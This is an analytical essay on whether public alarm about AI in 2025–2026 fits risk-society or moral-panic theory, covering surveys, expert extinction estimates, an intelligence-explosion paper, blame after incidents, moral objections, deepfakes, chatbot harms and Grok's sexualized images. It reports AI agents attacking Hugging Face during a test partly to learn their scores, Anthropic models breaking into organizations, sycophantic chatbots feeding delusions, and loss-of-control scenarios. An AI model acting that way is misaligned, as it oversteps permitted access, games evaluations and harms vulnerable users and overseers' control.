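The researchers are equally divided about what to do. In the AI Impacts survey, 34 per cent would be most optimistic if AI developed faster, 34 per cent if it developed more slowly and 29 per cent if it kept its current pace. The Cybernews survey, taken after the accidents, found that nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the most powerful systems and another 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary halt. This is weak evidence that the accidents changed researchers' minds, because the two surveys asked different questions and the Cybernews sample was only 103 people.

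### The argument over self-improving AI

Some of the disagreement concerns the possibility that AI systems could take over the research that improves AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) considers what would follow. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz.

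Chan and colleagues point out that only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI models. Companies can copy software, so once AI could do this research, a company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers. These would build systems that were even better at research, and years of progress might take months. Chan and colleagues call this an intelligence explosion. They think it could bring enormous benefits, but that people might have little oversight of the research and could permanently lose control of the systems it produced.

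The conclusion depends on whether extra researchers would speed up the work. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), Chan and colleagues accept that limited computer hardware, tasks that are hard to automate or diminishing returns could slow or prevent the process. For example, if every experiment needs a week on scarce chips, a million more researchers would mostly lengthen the wait for those chips. They think preliminary evidence favours acceleration despite these obstacles, but other experts can reasonably dispute this judgement.

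Some of the evidence in this debate comes from AI companies. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its systems completed 26 per cent of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier, and it used its own models to make these ratings. This goes a step beyond the dependence on experts that Beck described, because the technology being assessed produced the ratings.

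The best-known dissenter is Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Hinton and Bengio. He took no part in the paper, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. LeCun considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown, but he told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because AI will decide what information people see. Chan and colleagues also warn about concentrated power, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether AI might take that power for itself.

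The American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that current AI is less capable than its makers claim, and in September 2026 he disputed that OpenAI's newest model amounted to AGI. Yet in 2023 he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models and asked the US Senate to regulate the industry. Someone can doubt that superintelligence is near and still think that companies are behaving recklessly with the systems they have.

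Many researchers share at least part of this scepticism. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4 per cent thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, and 69.6 per cent thought the same of superintelligence. But 26.2 per cent thought AI could already improve itself with little human help.

Ungar says nobody can resolve such disputes, but events will settle part of the dispute about AI within a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI model would succeed at 80 per cent of software tasks that take an expert a full working day. The median expert said 2030, and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) said 2028. Knowing when AI can do a day's programming will not show whether a very capable system would escape human control.

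### Warnings from inside the industry

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees and executives of leading AI companies called for an international framework that could slow the most advanced AI if the risks outpaced human oversight (Hsiao, 2026, *AI researchers urge international safeguards*). After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, Evan Hubinger, the company's head of alignment (the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend), supported him. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

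The AI researchers who warn about AI also build it, and Ungar's contrast between alarms from above and alarms from below does not cover them. They can't arrest anybody or pass a law, and they aren't ordinary members of the public who have banded together to oppose a factory.

Researchers had raised concerns about their own technology before AI. In 1974 a group of American molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to suspend certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and the next year scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules. The public had hardly heard of the technique. Ungar's contrast was therefore already incomplete when he drew it, probably because he was thinking of nuclear power, whose opponents came largely from outside the industry.

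This doesn't rule out a moral panic either, since a well-paid researcher with a large following on X could be one of the middle-ranking agitators in Goode and Ben-Yehuda's account. The alarm does seem to have spread from experts to the public. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert said 62 per cent, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. In the 1970s, by contrast, lay people were more alarmed about nuclear power than experts were.

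The public is nonetheless uneasy about AI in general. In a 2025 Pew survey that Portfolio cites, only 17 per cent of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 56 per cent of AI experts. Ordinary people seem more likely than experts to dislike AI but less likely to expect a disaster from it.

Insiders' opinions are hard to weigh because insiders know the systems best and also have the most at stake. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from the Czech technology site SMARTmania, describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. When the interviewer brought up marketing, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. Palisade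 admits that its sample is not representative, since it found people through its own contacts and safety teams are overrepresented.

Self-selection can have a large effect on estimates of AI risk. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's average estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 50.5 per cent before anyone had spoken. That was about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023, and the organizers attribute much of the gap to who chose to attend.

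The AI Impacts survey probably underrepresents people at the leading companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey drew its names. That makes it a useful check on the views of insiders. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more, which he calls "ridiculously high". But about half of the researchers in the survey also gave at least 10 per cent, though for a broader outcome than extinction.

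Other insiders are far more pessimistic than the survey median. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Irving's statement set no time limit and Williams's is conditional, so the two figures can't be compared directly, and neither represents the views of the industry as a whole.

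### Who took the blame

After the accidents of 2026, people blamed the AI systems, the tests, the companies, the competition between the companies, and the government. The clearest case is the attack on Hugging Face by AI agents during an OpenAI test. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research investigated it at OpenAI's invitation. According to SMARTmania's summary of their findings, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test would score them. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr reports that the OpenAI researchers who ran the test did not know about the break-in at the time. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests.

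News reports often used wording that made the machines the culprits. The L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes "a swarm of 700 AI agents" that hacked a company to solve a problem. A folk devil does not have to be human. In 1991, after pit bull terriers had attacked several people, British newspapers demonized the breed, and within months Parliament outlawed breeding or selling the dogs. The newspapers also portrayed the owners as thugs. With AI, the hostility seems to fall almost entirely on the owners. The L.A. Times article discusses what companies and governments should do, and does not suggest that the agents deserve punishment.

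This could change if people came to see AI systems as persons of a sort. *Generative AI as a tool and as a social actor* (Saponaro, 2026) argues that the technology now simulates a human-like social actor. People might find it easier to hate a machine like that than software that malfunctioned, and a company might benefit if they did.

Calling a test "misconfigured" puts the fault in a setting rather than in a person or a decision. Such explanations point towards the routine practices that Ungar expected to end up with the blame. But Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, blamed the companies by name. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". He was condemning them for taking the risk, whatever harm results, and Cohen thought this kind of moral accusation could turn a technical alarm into a moral panic.

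Officials also investigated companies. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. At the end of September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC inquiry is weaker evidence of blame for the break-in, because Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack.

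Blame still shifted from one party to another. Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but were "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right about Anthropic, part of the fault lies with the race, which no single company controls. The companies' leaders prefer this explanation. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, and OpenAI also asked for binding national rules. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic employee, told Palisade that he had left because AI development needed real government oversight. President Trump emphasizes that America has to beat China, which places the responsibility on a foreign competitor.

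Irving objects to companies shifting blame this way. According to SMARTmania, he told Reuters that they exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination, since any of them could stop on its own. The race is a real constraint, because a company that stopped would lose money and perhaps its best staff to a rival that carried on. But companies can also use the race as an excuse, and one that cites it should be able to say what it would give up if the others agreed.

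The blame only partly followed Ungar's roulette. It moved among several targets but kept returning to OpenAI and Anthropic. Investigators could trace the Hugging Face attack to one company's agents within weeks, unlike the pollution in Beck's cases, where many factories poison the same river. Organized irresponsibility fits the race among AI companies better, where each company speeds up because the others do and can truthfully say that its own restraint would not remove the danger.

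The two companies also make unconvincing folk devils. They have lobbyists and lawyers, and Amodei and Altman responded partly by agreeing with their critics about the danger, which makes a hate campaign hard to sustain even if the critics suspect them of agreeing for show. The central accusation, that OpenAI's agents attacked another company, was also true.

Most of the people quoted here work in AI, study it or regulate it, so their statements do not show whom ordinary newspaper readers blamed.

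### Studies that apply Beck to AI

A few researchers have used Beck's theory to interpret AI. In the most detailed study, *AI and cybersecurity* (2024), Vulpe and colleagues searched the website of the American technology magazine WIRED for articles that mentioned both AI and cybersecurity. They found 138 from March 2023 to April 2024 and chose 30, preferring more recent articles and those whose titles pointed to AI-related security risks. They coded the articles by hand, paragraph by paragraph, and grouped the codes into themes.

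Beck would recognize most of the themes. The risks cross borders, because criminals who speak little English can now write convincing fraudulent emails in it. They are hard to see, and they weaken trust in institutions. They fall more heavily on poor and elderly people, which fits Beck's critics better than his slogan that smog is democratic.

WIRED often left individuals to manage the danger, for example by advising readers to install software updates. Vulpe and colleagues think this plays down the responsibility of companies and governments. Such everyday advice also matters in Hier's theory, but people who are scammed because they forgot to update their phones mostly harm themselves, so they are unlikely to be treated as folk devils.

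The study cannot show that Beck's account is better than Cohen's. Vulpe and colleagues made their codes by looking for passages that fitted Beck's theory, and they chose articles about security risks, so they were very likely to find his themes. They did not look for folk devils, hostility or exaggeration. A fairer test would take a random sample of articles, code them for the features of both theories and have a second person repeat the coding without knowing the first person's results.

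Their finding about sources is more informative, because it didn't depend on Beck. They listed everyone whose opinions the 30 articles presented, and found mostly government officials, security experts and company representatives. Only one was an ordinary person harmed by a crime, an anonymous Turkish victim of a cryptocurrency theft. Few came from outside the United States and Europe. This resembles what Hall and his colleagues found in crime reporting, and it does not support Ungar's view that alarm about technology rises from the grassroots. However, the articles all came from one magazine with an expert readership, and were published more than two years before the accidents of 2026.

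*Systemic AI risks* (2025), a conference talk about European law, suggests that AI doesn't quite fit Beck's theory. Its hypothesis is that older uncertainties came from not knowing how the environment or other people would behave, while uncertainty about AI comes from the general capabilities of the systems themselves. The talk offered no data, and the contrast seems overdrawn, because engineers have often not understood their own machines. Still, a reactor's designers know what it is for. OpenAI built its agents for a very wide range of tasks, and it did not know that hundreds of them would cooperate to attack another company until they had done it.

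## Moral order and physical harm in concern about AI

A novelist who thinks it dishonest to publish a machine's prose as one's own and an engineer who expects AI agents to shut down a power grid both object to AI, but they think different things are under threat. Most worries about AI concern at least one of these:

- The moral order, meaning shared ideas about how people should live. People who worry about this think AI endangers human dignity, honest work, intimacy, childhood or authorship.
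- People's bodies and incomes, which AI could harm through accidents, weapons, lost jobs or, at worst, extinction.
- Human control over events, including the power to overrule a machine or switch it off.

Losing control to AI can be a physical threat, a moral one or both. A passenger who wants a human driver because self-driving cars might crash should worry less as the cars become safer. But a defendant may think it wrong for software to sentence him even if he accepts that it would be fairer than a judge.

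Beck's risk society account is incomplete if much of the opposition to AI would continue even after AI was proven safe, and Cohen's moral panic account is incomplete if opposition follows the evidence of harm.

Researchers have tried to measure moral objections to AI separately from concern about physical harm. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, asked people whether machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, whether autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and whether using them is morally unacceptable. The questions don't mention how well the weapons work or how many civilians they kill. But someone who objects only because they expect the weapons to kill many civilians could agree with all three, and the study concedes that testing for that kind of opposition would require questions that vary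 the consequences.

### What people say they fear

Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports a survey of 5,023 American adults. Pew asked the 57 per cent who rated AI's risks to society as high to give their main reason in their own words.

Most polls suggest worries to respondents rather than asking them to name their own. Chapman University's yearly survey, covered in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), ranks a long list of American fears. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked directly about human survival. A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), asked what the government should treat as important.

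| Poll | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 2025 | Main reason for rating AI's risks as high, in people's own words | 27% loss of human abilities and connections, 18% effects on accurate information, 17% loss of control, 11% crime and other misuse |
| Chapman University | Spring 2026 | Fear of each item on a list | AI harming politics 3rd, AI hurting the economy 7th |
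| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC | October 2026 | Importance of government action on AI | About 80% rated keeping AI under human control "extremely" or "very" important, and about as many said so of protecting workers |

The format of a survey question can greatly change the answers. In 1987 the sociologists Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott reported an experiment in which they asked some Americans to name the country's most important problem. They asked others to choose from the energy shortage, public schools, legalized abortion and pollution, or to name a different problem if they preferred. Fewer than 3 per cent of the first group named any of the four, but 60 per cent of the second group picked one of them.

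Something similar probably happens with AI. About 10 per cent of adults in Pew's survey volunteered loss of control as their main reason for concern (17 per cent of the 57 per cent), while 73 per cent told Quinnipiac they were concerned about human survival. Concern may have risen between the two polls, after the attack on Hugging Face, which could explain some of the gap. But Pew counted only one reason per person, and Quinnipiac asked everyone it called about this danger. An open question probably understates how many people share a worry, while a question about a single worry exaggerates how much they think about it.

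Only 9 per cent of the people who explained their answers to Pew mentioned job losses (New Space Economy, 2025). When Pew asked directly in 2026, 71 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64 per cent in 2024. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) calls this the biggest fear for most people, but a person can expect fewer jobs and still worry more about something else.

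The most common answer in Pew's survey mainly concerns the moral order. One woman wrote that overcoming hardship was "essential to forming our character", and a teacher worried that children would stop developing their own curiosity. These answers also describe a harm, because a child who never learns to reason is worse off, but it is a harm to character that nobody would measure in deaths or lost wages.

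Chapman's list also mixes moral and physical fears. AI replacing people at work and AI harming personal relationships both ranked in the top 25. Fear of corrupt officials came first, as it does every year, so some of the fear of AI in politics may be distrust of politicians rather than of AI.

Polls that force a choice can leave out concern about the moral order. Quinnipiac asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity (52 per cent) or about autonomous AI agents doing so (33 per cent). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found the same ranking in September. These results suggest that people fear human misuse of AI more than autonomous AI, but someone whose main concern was the loss of human intimacy had no suitable answer to Quinnipiac's question.

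### Opposition that would survive proof of safety

Yoel Inbar, one of the psychologists who measured absolute opposition to GM food, has helped to apply a similar test to AI. Oldemburgo de Mello, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. They looked for three signs that people opposed a use on moral grounds:

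- Consequence insensitivity: they would oppose it however large the benefits and small the risks.
- Quantity insensitivity: they think a little of it is as wrong as a lot.
- Universalism: they think it wrong everywhere, including in countries where people accept it.

Depending on the use, between 6 and 44 per cent of participants were opposed, and most opponents showed these signs. If "most" means more than half, between 22 and 44 per cent of Americans would reject the least popular use even if it did no harm, and between 3 and 6 per cent would reject the most popular. The lower range is less certain, because an earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* found that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits in only three of four cases (AI-generated art, AI companions and legal AI). In his introduction to an essay by Oldemburgo de Mello, the Toronto psychologist Michael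 Inzlicht, a member of the team, says people who moralize AI "are a minority despite how loud they are".

The team also found that a person's attitudes to the different uses of AI tend to correlate. Someone who opposes AI art is likely to oppose legal AI, although the two carry quite different risks. Opponents usually gave practical reasons for their views. In Heterodox Academy's *Can We Think Clearly About AI?* (2026), Inzlicht concludes that part of the opposition is "a conviction that using AI is wrong, full stop".

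This conclusion is probably right about some people, but, as with GM food, opponents may be unable to imagine a harmless version of what they are asked about. Their attitudes toward these products could also be correlated because they distrust the companies that make them all. Sometimes people object for the practical reasons they give.

The strongest evidence is a study of behaviour. Researchers contacted earlier participants again, 75 days later in one case and 573 days later in another, and gave them a task in which using AI would have benefited them. People who had scored one standard deviation higher on moralization used AI 42 per cent less, so they gave up a benefit to act on their opposition. But it is still unclear what they objected to. A person who thinks that chatbots exploit artists may refuse to use one for the same reason that some shoppers pay more for clothes made without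 sweatshop labour, and evidence that the artists were well paid might change her mind.

Opposition to AI at work depends much more on how well the technology performs. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations for *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). According to the abstract, they distinguish resistance that fades as AI improves from resistance that persists however good it gets. *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, reports that people accepted automating about 30 per cent of occupations with today's AI, and 58 per cent if AI became better and cheaper than a human worker.

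Berkman Klein Center's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026) takes the study to show that resistance comes from doubts about feasibility, not ethical objections. This is an overstatement, because people still rejected automation in 42 per cent of occupations. Allwork.Space's *Americans Support AI Taking 30% Of Jobs, According to New Study* (2026) says that resistance was strong in jobs tied to trust, care and human meaning. However, moral objections do not explain all of the 42 per cent either. Someone could oppose automating lorry driving purely out of concern for drivers' wages, since better and cheaper AI would make drivers more likely to lose their jobs.

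Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) studied which features of an AI use make people reject it. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, they gave 589 Americans short descriptions of things people might do with AI, such as having a romantic relationship with a robot or letting AI decide criminal sentences. Each participant saw 12 of the 100 descriptions. They ticked whether each use was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural, and whether it reduced accountability, then rated how acceptable it was. Together, these five qualities predicted the average acceptability of a use very accurately.

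A regulator would weigh risk and benefit, whereas dishonesty and unnaturalness concern the moral order, and reduced accountability concerns control. So people judge AI partly by whether it is dangerous and partly by whether it offends them, as Hier would expect. The accuracy with which these qualities predicted acceptability is less impressive than it sounds, because participants judged the qualities just before they rated acceptability, and many may have called a use unnatural because they already disliked it. Eriksson and colleagues tried to allow for this by averaging the judgements of people who accepted a use with those of people who rejected it.

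People who had used AI more considered it more acceptable, and Chapman found that heavy users worry less. Familiarity may reassure people, or those who dislike AI may avoid it, as the behavioural study suggests some do.

The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* gives a clearer example of a moral objection. It found that people thought less of someone who used AI to write a personal message. They judged the user less caring, less trustworthy and lazier, even if the user had finished the message himself and been honest about the help. People who used AI to write code or organize a schedule were criticized far less. A safer chatbot would make no difference to the people who disapproved. Hier predicts that blame will fall on irresponsible users, and this is a mild case of it, since few people would want the police involved.

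### The Vatican on AI

Religious leaders state the moral objection more fully than survey participants do. In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI and human intelligence. They argued that AI is a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it, and that nobody should present a machine as a person. They also discussed physical dangers, including the worry among some AI researchers that autonomous weapons could threaten humanity's survival.

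Pope Leo XIV warned in his first encyclical, a letter of papal teaching, that AI could widen inequality, weaken democracy and damage what it means to be human, according to Religion News Service's *In his first encyclical, Pope Leo XIV says AI must serve humanity* (2026). OSV News' *Pope Leo's AI Encyclical Warns of Temptation to Build Future Excluding God* (2026) reports that the letter also covers unemployment, social control and warfare, and that he compared an AI future without God to the Tower of Babel. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII defended the rights of industrial workers, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

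Some of these warnings depend on what AI does. If it created more jobs than it destroyed, the pope would have less reason to warn of unemployment. Other warnings rest on beliefs about people that no test of a machine could refute. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026), for example, quotes his conviction that human beings always transcend "their data profiles and any possible technical simulation".

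In his teaching, as in Leo XIII's, work belongs to both categories because a job provides wages and dignity. A laid-off worker could still have reason to complain even if the government replaced his whole salary.

The pope greeted Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, at the Vatican presentation of his encyclical on AI. People in a moral panic would not treat a folk devil that way, so the encyclical doesn't seem to be a sign of one, even though Cohen put bishops among the people who man the moral barricades. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) compares the encyclical with Pope Francis's campaign on climate change, in which a religious leader gave moral reasons for acting on a danger that scientists had already established. The physical danger from AI is less certain, so the case for acting depends more on moral reasons. An encyclical shows what a pope teaches, which may differ from what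 Catholics believe.

### Products and catastrophe

The data support different explanations for different worries. Much of the opposition to AI art, AI companions and the use of AI for personal messages would probably remain even if these were proven safe, and Beck's theory does not explain this opposition. Public acceptance of automation at work depends heavily on how well it performs, and the remaining objections are both moral and economic. As with GM food, moral objections alone do not amount to a moral panic, and these studies did not measure hostility towards any group.

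Existential concern is a separate attitude, and many people hold it without rejecting AI products. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73 per cent were concerned about human survival, while no more than 44 per cent of participants in the moralization surveys opposed any single use of AI. If both figures describe the same public, at least 29 per cent of Americans are concerned about survival but do not oppose even the least popular use. It would therefore be a mistake to cite the moralization studies, whose published results concern opposition to particular uses, as evidence that fear of catastrophe is only disguised distaste.

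Polling suggests that evidence of safety matters to people's views on powerful AI. When Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do, 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent chose to slow down. In the same poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if they delayed development. Someone who thought powerful AI wrong in itself would have little reason to want a safety evaluation. This evidence is indirect, because Quinnipiac did not ask whether people would drop their objections once a system had passed.

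Part of the existential concern about AI is about losing control, and it would remain however good AI's safety record was. Suppose an AI system governed every country competently and peacefully, but nobody could ever vote it out. No one would have died, but people would have permanently lost control of their future. Many people would object to this as they would to a kind dictator. They could use evidence to judge how likely such a future is, but they would not need evidence of harm to reject it.

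## Short scares about AI and the lasting fear of catastrophe

Existential concern about AI competes for attention with scares about more specific harms. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, there have been major scares about faked recordings of politicians in the 2024 elections, chatbots that seemed to harm teenagers, and sexualized pictures of real people that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok produced around January 2026. The table applies Goode and Ben-Yehuda's five criteria for a moral panic to these scares and to existential concern.

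| Criterion | Election deepfakes | Chatbots and teenagers | Grok images | Existential concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | High before the vote | High and rising | Intense for weeks | Lasting, with peaks |
| Hostility | Little | Towards the companies | Towards X and Musk | Little until 2026, then towards AI companies |
| Consensus | Broad | Broad | Very broad | None |
| Disproportionality | Yes, for 2024 | Unsettled | No | Nobody can show it |
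| Volatility | Yes | Not so far | Yes, though investigations continue | Only in attention |

### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

A deepfake is a realistic but fake image, video or recording made with AI. Columbia Journalism Review's *Mindless Reply* (2024) dates the press's panic about deepfakes to the spring of 2023, when Republicans answered President Biden's re-election announcement with an AI-generated advertisement. The Associated Press later suggested that deepfakes might "threaten democracy itself". In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk and warned that AI was amplifying it.

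That month voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a copy of Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a New Orleans street magician had made the recording in 20 minutes for $1. The political consultant who hired the magician faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, though a jury acquitted the consultant in 2025. PolitiFact thinks the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it.

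The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in WIRED's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, had openly used a copy of his own voice to talk to voters. They estimated that the other 39 fakes would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars each to make without AI. The News Literacy Project, which tracked false claims about the American election, found seven times as many "cheap fakes", such as misleadingly edited videos, as AI fakes. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, also found that only a fraction of political deepfakes were deceptive.

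Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the WIRED database may have many gaps. Another list has 133 entries, and neither would include a fake that nobody detected. But a fake has to reach many people to destabilize a country, and fakes that reach many people usually attract fact-checkers. The predictions for 2024 were therefore probably exaggerated, though later and better tools may do more harm.

The alarm was also volatile. Kapoor and Narayanan found similar worries before the 2020 election and after the release of new language models in 2019 and 2023. In 1912, amid worry about retouched photographs, an American bill would have made it a crime to edit a photograph without the subject's consent. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that blaming AI is comforting because it makes misinformation seem to have a single solution. However, the public never turned on a group of people, so the episode resembles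 the Y2K scare more than a moral panic.

### Chatbots, teenagers and "AI psychosis"

Companion chatbots are programs that act as a friend or romantic partner. In October 2024 the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old Florida boy who had died by suicide, sued Character.AI, whose companion chatbot he had become attached to. Later cases have mostly concerned ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in 2025. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports their claim that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts, and OpenAI's reply that any harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse" of ChatGPT.

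The lawsuits against OpenAI multiplied in the autumn of 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general filed separately on 14 October, with long identical passages. In the same week, lawyers sued over the death of Mathias Habib, who was 15, and on behalf of two people who say ChatGPT made them psychotic (IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026). In November Oregon sued for at least $2 billion. Its complaint cites tests in which Common Sense Media, a children's media group, sent the teenage version of ChatGPT more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. In a quarter of cases the chatbot offered no source of help, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026).

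These complaints are one side's account. Saved conversations are good evidence of what a chatbot wrote, but they can't show whether a teenager would have lived if it had written something else.

"AI psychosis" is a media label for delusions that develop or worsen during long conversations with a chatbot. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) explains that doctors don't recognize it as a diagnosis and that nobody has established that chatbots cause it. There are several counts of cases, and they measure different things:

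- *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project, which collects such cases, had documented almost 300, and that press reports linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths.
- OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 560,000 people.
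- Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at an American hospital system. They found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, or 0.013 per cent.

OpenAI's figure is less alarming than it sounds, because about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, so a service with 800 million weekly users would have many psychotic users even if it never harmed anyone. OpenAI also warns that its method produces false positives. The hospital figure is probably too low, because doctors record chatbot use only if it comes up. Bergson and colleagues say their estimate agrees with OpenAI's, but the comparison means little because theirs covers patients over more than three years and OpenAI's covers users in a single week.

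Their details on individual patients are more useful. In 18 of the 28 cases, the chatbot seemed to amplify symptoms the patient already had, and in only three did it seem to set off psychosis in someone previously healthy. The youngest patient was 17 and the median age was 27.5, so much of the evidence on AI psychosis is about adults, while the public worries mostly about children.

Chatbots could plausibly cause this harm because they tend to agree with their users, a behavior researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic Chatbots* uses a mathematical model to show that even a perfectly rational user can become confident of something false if the chatbot selects evidence that fits their views. Limiting the chatbot to true statements reduces the effect but doesn't remove it, because the chatbot can still choose only the facts that support the user's belief. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals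 through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) studied about 391,000 messages from 19 people who had been through such episodes. Nine of them had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about faster-than-light travel.

Individual cases are still hard to interpret. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose chatbot suggested that she had supernatural powers. She arrived at hospital with delusions, but she also had a fever and had not slept for a week, so the chatbot was not the only possible cause.

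Nobody can yet tell whether the alarm over chatbots is out of proportion. The risk to an average user is evidently small, but a court can reasonably hold a company responsible for a rare death that it could have prevented. The alarm isn't volatile, since it was still growing two years after the first prominent lawsuit. As in the other AI cases, people direct their hostility at a company with good lawyers. Hardly anyone blames the teenagers, although OpenAI's defence in the Raine case comes close.

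### Grok's sexualized images

In late December 2025, X users began asking the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Requests rose sharply on 31 December after Elon Musk, who owns X, shared a picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. Using AI models and some manual checks, they estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualized images of women.

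The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a broader definition that included men and children, and estimated that Grok made about three million sexualized images in eleven days. It found 101 sexualized images of children in a random sample of 20,000 images and inferred that Grok had made about 23,000. Allowing only for sampling error, the true number would be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. The group counted anyone in swimwear as sexualized, whether or not they had consented, so its total must include some jokes like Musk's picture. Even if only a tenth of the three million were abusive, that would be 300,000 images. By comparison, one of the largest websites for deepfake pornography held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

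The victims were identifiable people. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Grok edited an image of a woman whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis to show her body in a bikini. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found that people had used Grok's separate app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

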